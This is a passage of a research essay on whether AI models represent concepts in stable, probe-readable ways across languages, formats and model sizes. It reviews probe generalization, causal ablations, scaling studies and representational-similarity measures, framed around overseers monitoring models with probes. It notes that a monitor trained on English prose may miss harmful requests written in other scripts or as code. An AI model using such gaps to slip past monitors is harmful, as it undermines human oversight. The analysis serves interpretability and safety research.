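A probe trained on both languages learns the weights (1, 1) and makes no mistakes on new sentences. A probe trained only on English learns (1, 0), so it gives every French sentence a score of 0 and gets half of them right. The layer represents falsehood in both languages, but not in a common format.

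Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern in monkeys' neurons. The monkeys learned how to respond to four images, and the correct responses switched from time to time without warning, so they had to keep track of which set of rules (the context) was in force. Shortly after an image appeared, a classifier could decode the context from part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy on new trials of the types it was trained on, but its accuracy on other types (cross-condition accuracy) was at chance. In another prefrontal area, just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was again about 90%, and cross-condition accuracy was about 80%.

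They also report that cross-condition accuracy fell when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding accuracy showed no significant change. The difference between the two measures is smaller than this suggests. In the two prefrontal areas, cross-condition accuracy fell by about 7 points on average and ordinary accuracy by 5 or 6, but the ordinary drop was not significant because the estimate was much noisier.

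### The parallelism score

The other measure skips the classifier. For each condition, take the average activation for false sentences and subtract the average for true ones. This gives a difference vector d for English and another for French, and the parallelism score is the cosine between them:

parallelism score = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

For (2, 0.5) and (1.8, −0.3), the dot product is 3.6 − 0.15 = 3.45 and the lengths are about 2.06 and 1.82, so the score is about 0.92. Anisotropy has little effect on this score because subtraction removes whatever all the activations share. With more than two conditions, the score is the average cosine over every pair of difference vectors. Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume which conditions belonged together, so they tried all the pairings and kept the highest score. This inflates the result, so they corrected for it by repeating the procedure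 on shuffled data.

A high parallelism score does not guarantee that a probe will transfer. Suppose true and false English sentences lie at 0 and 2 along the falsehood direction, and a probe puts its threshold at 1. If French sentences lie at 3 and 5, the difference vectors are perfectly parallel, but the probe classifies every French sentence as false and is right half the time. It still ranks every false French sentence above every true one, with an AUROC of 100%, so the overseer only has to move the threshold. Generalization can also fail because true and false sentences lie much closer together in French, or because their activations scatter more widely. I would therefore report both parallelism and cross-condition accuracy, since high parallelism with low accuracy suggests an easier fix than low scores on both.

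### Shared cues and layers picked afterwards

All these measures can give a high score to the wrong property. If the false sentences in an English set happen to be longer than the true ones, their French translations will probably be longer too. A probe that has learned length will then do well in both languages, and the difference vectors will be parallel because both contain length. The best defence is to break the correlation between length and falsehood in the test condition, for instance by using short false sentences and long true ones in French. A probe for length will then score below 50%.

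*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a different check, the control task. The researcher gives the inputs arbitrary labels and measures how well the probe learns them. This exposes a probe flexible enough to learn almost any labelling, but it won't expose one that relies on the length cue, because that cue is in the activations.

Picking the best layer can also produce a false positive. Suppose a model has 40 layers, none of which carries the property across languages, and a researcher tests each on 100 sentences. Chance alone typically moves each accuracy about 5 points from 50%, so the best of 40 independent results would be around 61%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is somewhat smaller. The researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer on one half of the data and reporting its score on the other half.

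### Does the model use it?

A property can pass every test so far and still play no part in what the model does. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. Probes can also miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, it found places where probes recovered little about the count but swapping the activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the same kind of place, but swapping the activations didn't change the answer.

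Testing causal use therefore means changing the activations and watching the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after telling the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature aligned with the probe's weights, and the other measured how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to the feature. Only 22 of the top 200 features were the same in both rankings.

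Removing up to 54 of the shared features flipped as many as 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of this difference is expected, because the shared features were chosen partly for their effect on the output. The difference also shrank when features were ranked on half the statements and tested on the rest. Removing shared features then flipped 12% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Even with this smaller difference, the features the probe weighs most are a poor guide to what drives the answer.

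Zeng and Wang offer evidence that an invariant format can affect behaviour. They turned the monkeys' task into text with nonsense words and gave it to 11 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. In some sessions, a model inferred after a single error that all the rules had switched. Those sessions had higher cross-condition accuracy for the context (0.85 against 0.75 in the other sessions) and a higher parallelism score (0.50 against 0.41). Zeng and Wang then trained the models to make the difference vectors parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with this inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Applying the training only to the lower layers helped little, while applying it to the higher layers gave the largest gain. However, the training needed labels for the hidden context, so it may have taught the models something about the task as well as rearranging their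 activations.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of stability with causal use. The study tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. The models had to infer the relation from examples in the prompt, which came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

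Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in two ways. For the causal ranking, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation was lost. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Adding up the outputs of the highest-ranked heads gives a *function vector*.

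The invariance ranking uses the cosine between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head ranks higher the better its high cosines coincide with pairs that share a relation, whatever their format. The sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs is a *concept vector*.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped much more by relation, though they still varied somewhat with format. The two kinds of vector also came mostly from different attention heads. The top five heads for each kind did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 had at most four in common.

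The concept vectors are stable partly because of how Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads, so the effect of adding the vectors to a model's activations is better evidence. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama a prompt that mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". Without an added vector, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the largest change in next-token probability after they added each antonym vector.

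| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector had the larger effect when the formats matched, but when they differed, it carried over the format of the prompts it came from. These figures probably overstate the effects of both vectors slightly, since Opiełka and colleagues tuned the intervention strength on antonym prompts.

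Concept vectors can therefore influence an answer, but apparently only when the relation is already present in the prompt, since they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated the causal ranking in the large Llama, moving activations from one format to another, none of the top five concept-vector heads appeared among the top five causal heads for any pair of formats. The concept-vector heads may be a backup that matters only when other heads fail. The study does not rule this out, and replacing one head at a time could easily miss it.

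A stable readout may therefore not show what determines the model's output. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues had already found cases where the concept vector represented the right relation but Llama gave a wrong answer. An overseer who chooses a monitor for its stability across formats could end up reading heads like these, which indicate what a prompt is about but poorly predict what the model will do with it. Reading the function-vector heads would track the model's behaviour more closely, but a linear probe trained on them with open-ended questions would probably need retraining for multiple choice.

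## Whether invariance and readability grow with model size

Premise 1 is a claim about a trend, so researchers test it by applying one of these measures to models of different sizes. Ideally the models would differ only in number of parameters, but larger models have often been trained on more text or different text, and they may also be newer. In most of the studies below, the models differ in at least one of these ways as well as in size.

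### A change of script or wording

Karne scored five Gemma models separately, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. When he gave a model the same Serbian sentence in both scripts, the overlap in active features rose steadily with size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts halved, from 0.42 to 0.21, so the gap between the two measures grew from 0.08 to 0.44. This is good evidence for premise 1, because the larger models treated the two scripts more alike and separated different meanings better.

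The result was less impressive when the wording changed. The next table shows the similarity gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences in the same language and script.

| Parameters | English | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 billion | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 27 billion | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

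Only the Serbian gaps grew with model size. The English gap stayed flat across a hundredfold increase, although Karne describes all three as converging at sufficient scale. The overlap between paraphrases also fell in all three columns, by 17% to 24%. Karne suggests that larger models have finer features, which pick up small differences between paraphrases. If each English gap is divided by the largest gap its baseline allows, the score falls with model size, from 0.43 to 0.35. With the same correction, the script score still rises, from 0.14 to 0.56.

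The simplest explanation is that the larger models are better at Serbian. In the smallest model, even unrelated Serbian sentences in Latin script had an overlap of 0.49, so it was probably not distinguishing their meanings well. In simple English, which all five models handle, invariance did not increase with size. If so, scale extends invariance to more kinds of input but does not increase it on inputs a model already handles well.

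The study has only one model of each size, so it can't separate the effects of size and training data. Karne also used a dictionary of 65,536 features for every model, which may not suit the smallest and largest models equally well.

### A change of language

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some circuits were specific to one language, while others worked independently of language. The language-independent circuits were more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable Anthropic model. Anthropic also describes features that English, French and Chinese share.

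Circuits are better evidence than similar activations, because they show how the model gets to its answer. But a comparison of two models can't establish a trend, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size or training data of either.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests whether models share representations across languages only because English dominates their training text and they convert everything into it. It retrains models with different proportions of English and finds that shared representations form even when no language dominates, although the mixture does affect how the models represent each language. The experiment doesn't show how this sharing changes with model size.

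### A change of word order

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn "impossible languages", versions of English with rules that no human language has. In one version, each sentence runs backwards after a random point. In another, a marker that belongs directly after the verb appears four words later. A third shuffles the words in a fixed way that depends only on sentence length. As a control, a fourth shuffles them at random, so there is no rule to learn.

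Jia and colleagues trained existing models further on each version and measured their perplexity on new text. Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The table shows how much higher perplexity was than on comparable ordinary English.

| Version | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
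|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker moved | 32.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

The largest improvement is between GPT-2 and all the other models, but it is little evidence about the effect of size. By the study's estimates, the smallest Qwen model took more than 7,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2 but has only about four times as many parameters. Nearly all of the difference in computing power comes from the larger amount of training data.

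The Qwen models make a fairer comparison because each was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Their gaps changed little between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the improvement came from the 14-billion-parameter model. Only the random shuffle's gap widened with size. This pattern is desirable because a more invariant model should be less affected by changes that preserve meaning and more affected by changes that destroy it.

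However, perplexity after further training measures how well a model learns a new code. A model could learn backwards English well by building separate representations for it, and a probe trained on ordinary English would then fail on the backwards text.

Jia and colleagues also disabled parts of one layer at a time. Doing this to a higher layer raised perplexity by about 7 in the smallest model, GPT-2, and by 0.5 in the largest, a Qwen model, which they take as evidence that larger models process meaning better. But the two increases are similar in proportion to the models' original perplexities, which were between 21 and 43 for GPT-2 and between 2.3 and 3.4 for the Qwen model.

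### Prose, code and mathematics

Human languages have a lot in common, so switching from prose to code is a harder test of invariance than switching between languages. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote out 18 reasoning concepts in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list. One concept was modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". They trained a probe to identify the concept in one form and tested it on another, where guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

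They also tested whether the forms were interchangeable inside the model. While the model processed a concept in mathematical notation, they replaced the last token's activations with those from the English version and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. They repeated the test for English and code.

| Model | Probe accuracy on a new form | Tokens kept, English to maths | Tokens kept, English to code |
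|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) | 32.7% | 71% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.8% | 68% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 65% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 68% | 16% |

Probe accuracy mostly rises with size, but only two of the models, the Qwens, come from the same family, and their accuracy differs by 7 points. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and learned mostly from English web pages, so its low score on a test that includes Chinese and French is unsurprising. Mistral beats the slightly larger Llama by 6 points. Yuan and Su attribute this to Mistral's training data but did not test that explanation.

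Llama's lower score doesn't rule out a common representation of the concepts. Yuan and Su averaged each concept's activations over all six forms and found the ten directions along which the averages differed most. Using only those directions, the probe scored 71.9% on Llama and 70.5% on Mistral. Variation due to form in Llama's other directions had made the concepts harder to detect. But an overseer would need labelled examples in every form to find these directions, so a probe trained only on prose would not benefit.

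The replacement test shows no gain from size. In every model, English was fairly interchangeable with mathematical notation but not with code, and the largest model had the lowest score for code. Form also remained the main influence on how activations were arranged. From GPT-2 XL to Mistral, the correlation between that arrangement and the concepts rose from 0.10 to 0.20, but its correlation with form rose equally, from 0.43 to 0.53.

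Some of the probe's success may also come from cues that the versions of an example share. In the published example of modus ponens, the English and French versions are both about rain making the ground wet, and the Python function is called "modus_ponens". A probe could match the topic across languages, and a model could identify the concept in code from the function's name without following the logic.

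### A change of context

Zeng and Wang's task with nonsense words covers the widest range of model sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models more often inferred from a single error that all the rules had switched. The rank correlation with size was 0.89, where 1 would mean that every larger model did this more often than every smaller one.

The trend in their activations was weaker. Just before the model responded, the rank correlation with model size was 0.49 for the hidden context's cross-condition accuracy (P = 0.12) and 0.40 for its parallelism score (P = 0.23). Just before the nonsense word appeared, the parallelism score rose significantly with size (0.66, P = 0.03), but cross-condition accuracy did not (0.35, P = 0.30).

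These results don't rule out the trend. With 11 models, a correlation has to be about 0.6 to be significant at the usual threshold of P = 0.05, and a correlation of 0.49 would be significant with about 17 models. But Zeng and Wang tested several measures, so one significant result among them is weak support for premise 1.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, compared how models arranged object concepts relative to one another when the examples at the start of a prompt changed. The models had to name an object from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite", after seeing up to 48 other descriptions with their answers. The arrangement was more stable in larger models such as Llama-3.1 70B. These models also did the task better, so the stability may partly reflect a better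 grasp of the task. The whole arrangement can also rotate while the concepts keep their positions relative to one another, which would leave a fixed probe pointing in the wrong direction.

Larger models can be less affected by some changes in context and more affected by others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measures how much a misleading word in the prompt raises the model's score for producing that word. Between the Pythia models with 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the effect fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the word appeared in a false statement related to the question, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when it appeared in random text. The random text multiplied the misleading word's odds, relative to a word whose score stayed the same, by about 5 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. The Cerebras-GPT model family showed the same pattern.

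| What changes | Study | Parameters | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Karne | 0.27 to 27 billion | Large gain |
| Wording | Karne | 0.27 to 27 billion | Gain in Serbian, none in English |
| Language | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Two Claude models, sizes unpublished | More prominent shared circuits |
| Word order | Jia and colleagues | 0.5 to 14 billion (Qwen only) | Small gain, mostly in the largest model |
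| Prose, code or maths | Yuan and Su | 1.6 to 8 billion | Better probe accuracy, no gain in interchangeability |
| Nonsense words and responses | Zeng and Wang | 0.5 to 72 billion | Positive trend, mostly not significant |
| Examples in the prompt | Xu and colleagues | Up to 72 billion | More stable arrangement of concepts |
| Misleading words in the prompt | *Better and Worse with Scale* | 0.41 to 12 billion | Better with related text, worse with random text |

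The clearest gains come where the smallest model could barely handle the input, as with Serbian in the 270-million-parameter Gemma or Chinese in GPT-2 XL. None of these studies compared models that differ in size but do equally well on a task, which could show whether competence explains the trend.

### Separating size from data and training

The Pythia models allow a nearly ideal comparison across sizes. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), six of them, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. The only part of the training recipe that varies with size is the peak learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model.

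Weilun Xu (2026) studied seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. The last step in a language model turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token, and it responds to some directions in activation space more than others. In every model, the distances between inputs matched those directions better than random sets of directions of the same size, by 9 to 24 standard deviations at the best layer. During training, the match in the late layers persisted in models with at least 2,048 activations per layer but faded in those with at most 1,024, even as the smaller models' predictions kept improving.

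This is some of the best evidence for an effect of size itself, but it concerns prediction rather than invariance. Whether two sentences mean the same thing does not determine whether they call for the same next word. The smaller models also still had the structure. A few dominant directions had drifted away from those the last step uses, and removing these dominant directions restored the match. A suitable probe might therefore still read the small models well, much as Lee and colleagues recovered texture from the macaque recordings by removing contrast.

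Xu's later work suggests caution about all comparisons based on distance. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), he altered final activations along the directions that the model's last step amplifies least. These changes moved the scores over the whole vocabulary less than random changes of the same length did, yet on average they altered the prediction several times as much, because they affected the difference between the few most likely tokens. Two representations can therefore be almost identical on a similarity measure and still lead to different outputs.

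Training data and design can also outweigh size. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) compares how much the spread of attention over earlier tokens shrinks between early and late layers. The reduction was 82% in Pythia-410M but only 31% in Llama-3.2-1B, which has more than twice as many parameters. The difference may arise because groups of attention heads in Llama share some components to save memory. The largest reduction, 86%, was in Phi-2, which was trained on carefully selected text. The vectors that attention uses to find relevant tokens were also more distinct from each other in Phi-2 (average cosine 0.03 to 0.05 in most layers, against 0.11 to 0.13 in Pythia-410M).

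Other measures depend on the type of text. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tests whether the tokens of a prompt are arranged like the branches of a tree, and finds that parameter count alone predicts this poorly. Among models specialised in mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter version had a less tree-like arrangement than the smaller one on every type of text. Most of the visible effect of size was in the first few layers and near the end, so looking only at the final layer could lead to the wrong conclusion about the middle ones.

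Differences in training can complicate comparisons between small and large models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, affects how many directions the model's last step effectively uses. The final activations hardly varied on the same measure, so they may be safer to compare. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the geometry of activations goes through three phases during training rather than changing steadily in one direction. A small and a large model could finish training at different points in this sequence.

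Zeng and Wang show most clearly that training can raise invariance without any increase in model size. They trained their models further on sequences from the task, then tested them with new nonsense words. Cross-condition accuracy for the hidden context rose from 0.59 to 0.67, the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, and the share of sessions in which a model inferred the switch from 16% to 76%. If a developer trains each new generation of models on more tasks of this kind, the resulting rise in invariance could therefore look like an effect of scale.

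### Whether people find larger models easier to read

Premise 2 concerns whether people can recognise the concepts a model forms. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by asking people to predict when individual units would respond. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

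The study covered nine image classifiers, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and 30 participants per unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. When the explanatory images were real photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with any model than with GoogLeNet, and slightly worse with the newer ViT and ConvNeXt designs. Synthetic images, which an algorithm had generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped participants less than photographs did.

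GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model that Olah found easier to interpret than AlexNet. If his curve describes vision models correctly, readability stopped improving soon after InceptionV1, although accuracy kept rising. Models whose decisions were more like people's were also no easier to read. Language models' output does become more human-like with size. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), for example, text generated by six Pythia models moved closer in meaning to human completions as parameter count rose. That alone is no reason to expect their internal concepts to become clearer.

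The score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were extreme cases. One was among the photographs in the whole dataset that activated the unit most strongly, and the other was among those that activated it most weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs on two models. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic explanations they dropped almost to chance.

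Training data seems to have affected which layers contained the readable units. In a ViT trained on 1 million labelled images, a layer's depth was weakly correlated with its readability score (rank correlation 0.26). In the same design trained on 400 million captioned images, the correlation was 0.64, so later layers tended to be easier to read than earlier ones. For a ResNet, the correlation rose less, from 0.16 to 0.39. Model size was constant in both comparisons, but the training method changed along with the data, since the models trained on captions learned to match images to text.

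The study's main limitation is that it tested single units. A probe may easily read a concept that no single unit tracks reliably, as in the macaque recordings. In the logical-conclusions test by Villuri and colleagues, the probe did improve slightly with model size. Larger models could therefore become easier to read with probes without becoming easier for people to read. Overseers would then have good detectors for concepts they already know to look for, but little help in discovering others.

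### From small open models to frontier models

The largest models in these comparisons have 70 to 72 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 30 billion. Outside researchers can't run the same tests on the leading proprietary models because developers don't give them access to the activations. Zeng and Wang tested four proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could measure only their behaviour. These models generally inferred the switch more often than the open ones. Zeng and Wang list size, training data and post-training as possible reasons, but behavioural tests alone can't separate their effects.

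Later training makes it particularly hard to extrapolate from these results to frontier models. Yuan and Su used only base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Zeng and Wang's internal measurements also used only base models. Frontier models go through a great deal of further training, and a modest amount of it changed the geometry substantially in Zeng and Wang's experiment, so a trend among base models might not hold in frontier models.

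Karne's results support the most specific prediction. The English gap did not grow, and the Serbian gaps levelled off at about the same value by 12 billion parameters. If this continues, a frontier model will represent rewordings of simple English no more consistently than a small model does. It will do better only on inputs that small models handle badly, such as rare languages and unusual notation. That would still help an overseer who trains a probe on English and worries that someone will write a harmful request in another script. Yuan and Su warn that code may remain a weak point, because safety training and testing happen mostly in prose and the largest model they tested was no better at treating prose and code alike.

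Frontier developers could test the prediction. Many train a series of smaller models before a large one. They could train such a series on identical text and measure cross-condition accuracy for a concept such as falsehood at each size. To find out whether size has an effect beyond making models more competent, they would also need to compare the models on inputs that all of them handle equally well.

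## Whether different models come to represent inputs alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for premise 3, that different models form their concepts in compatible ways. It proposes that neural networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that scale drives the convergence. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models that learn from either come to represent the world behind them.

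Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of the 19 test tasks represented the photographs more alike. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models, although they had learned only from text.

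Huh and colleagues also show how models could come to represent inputs alike in an idealised world. Some models learn which observations tend to occur together. Training pushes the dot product of two observations' activations towards log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, then two captions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding images do. A vision model and a language model that both learned this way would end up with the same dot products. Real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a photograph. More detailed captions did make the two kinds of model's representations more alike.

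### Why harder tasks might force agreement

Huh and colleagues begin their explanation for convergence with the idea that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, had already used this argument to explain why networks that recognise objects resemble the primate visual system. Under what they call the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions. For example, many very different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Any two networks that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to work in the same way.

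Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. They admit that this makes the principle a tautology. But the solutions to the harder task needn't be similar, because even a small set can contain very different members.

Larger models also complicate the argument because they can form more representations. Suppose a small network can form 1,024 different representations, and each new task rules out half of those that remain, so that ten tasks leave only one. A larger network that can form about a million would still have about a thousand left after the same ten tasks. Cao and Yamins therefore expect their approach to work best when networks are just large enough for the task. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly so. Convergence with scale therefore depends on this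 tendency as well as on harder tasks.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems. One concerns a step, common in neural networks, that replaces negative values with zero. If two networks are linearly related both before and after this step, and their task makes real use of it, their individual units must match apart from scaling. For example, if one network has units a and b where another has a + b and a − b, a linear map converts one pair into the other before the step, but no linear map does so afterward. A second theorem covers networks with no redundant units. If two such networks agree at the final layer, they also agree at the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

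Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks meet these conditions. Their result is also weaker for transformers, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. For this stream, the theory predicts only that different models' representations are linearly related, rather than that their individual units match. Even if the theory held exactly, an overseer who reads the residual stream would still have to fit a map between the models.

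### Two ways to compare models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall layout of two models' activations. It starts by giving both models the same n inputs and subtracting each model's average activation. The dot product of every pair of inputs, including each input with itself, then gives an n-by-n table for each model. If K and L are the two tables, CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

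CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if one layout is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The models can differ in width (the number of activations per layer) because both tables are n by n.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a looser measure. It finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each model, takes the share that appears in both lists, and averages this share over all inputs. It ignores how close the neighbours are. In this example, each of two imaginary models has a single unit:

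| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 100 |
| Van | 11 | 101 |
| Oak | 100 | 10 |
| Elm | 101 | 11 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score for k = 1 is 100%. CKA is only 0.11 because the vehicles and trees have swapped positions. A probe that classifies values above 50 as trees in model A would flag vehicles in model B.

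CKA can also understate how similar two models are. Yamins and Nayebi point out that it changes when a model has extra copies of a unit, although the copies add no information. Suppose two models share 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, but the second model contains one of those units 100 times. CKA is then about 0.20, even though a linear map could carry every concept from one model to the other.

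### Why scale inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that greater width and depth can raise similarity scores even between models that have nothing in common. For example, to isolate the effect of width, two models of width d can be given activations drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Within each model, an input's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot product with another input is typically about √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.

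In the top line of the CKA formula, the n self-comparisons contribute about nd², and the other terms largely cancel out. In the bottom line, the self-comparisons again contribute nd², but the other terms are squared, so they add about n²d instead of cancelling. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models have a CKA score of 0.33 at width 512 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Lowering the score at width 4,096 to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. The problem remains when the models are related, since Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA can approach 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity.

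This problem barely affects the neighbour measure. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its neighbours in the other. For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.01 at any width. The highest vision-language score Huh and colleagues reported was 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. They leave open how much of the gap between that score and full agreement is noise.

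Depth matters because researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. This inflates the result, just as picking the best layer for a probe does, and deeper models have more pairs to pick from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

### Finding the right zero point

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs, a method they call null calibration:

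1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, then set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
5. Calculate (original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the original score is below the threshold.

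Shuffling removes only the correspondence between images and captions, while preserving the width and depth of both models and the layout of each one's activations. Suppose a narrow pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.33, and a wide pair scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of about 0.25, so the apparent gain from width is an artefact. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest score doesn't work, because picking the highest raises the score again.

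They applied the method to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
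| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears. However, a correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and it is hard to estimate precisely from only 12 language models in three families. The corrected version of CKA supports their conclusion better. In all 204 pairs, the models were more similar than expected by chance on both kinds of measure, so they share some global structure. The evidence is weak only for the claim that they share more of it as they become more capable.

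The critique has little effect on the main experiments of Huh and colleagues, who compared nearest neighbours because CKA showed only a very weak trend. It is a bigger problem for their idealised argument, which implies that models will come to have the same dot products and therefore a CKA of 1. Those models would agree on the overall layout of their representations, which is where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

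Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other. They also tested whether models agree on how close those neighbours are, using a form of CKA that responds only to very short distances. After calibration, most pairs of models agreed no more than expected by chance.

### Relations and distances

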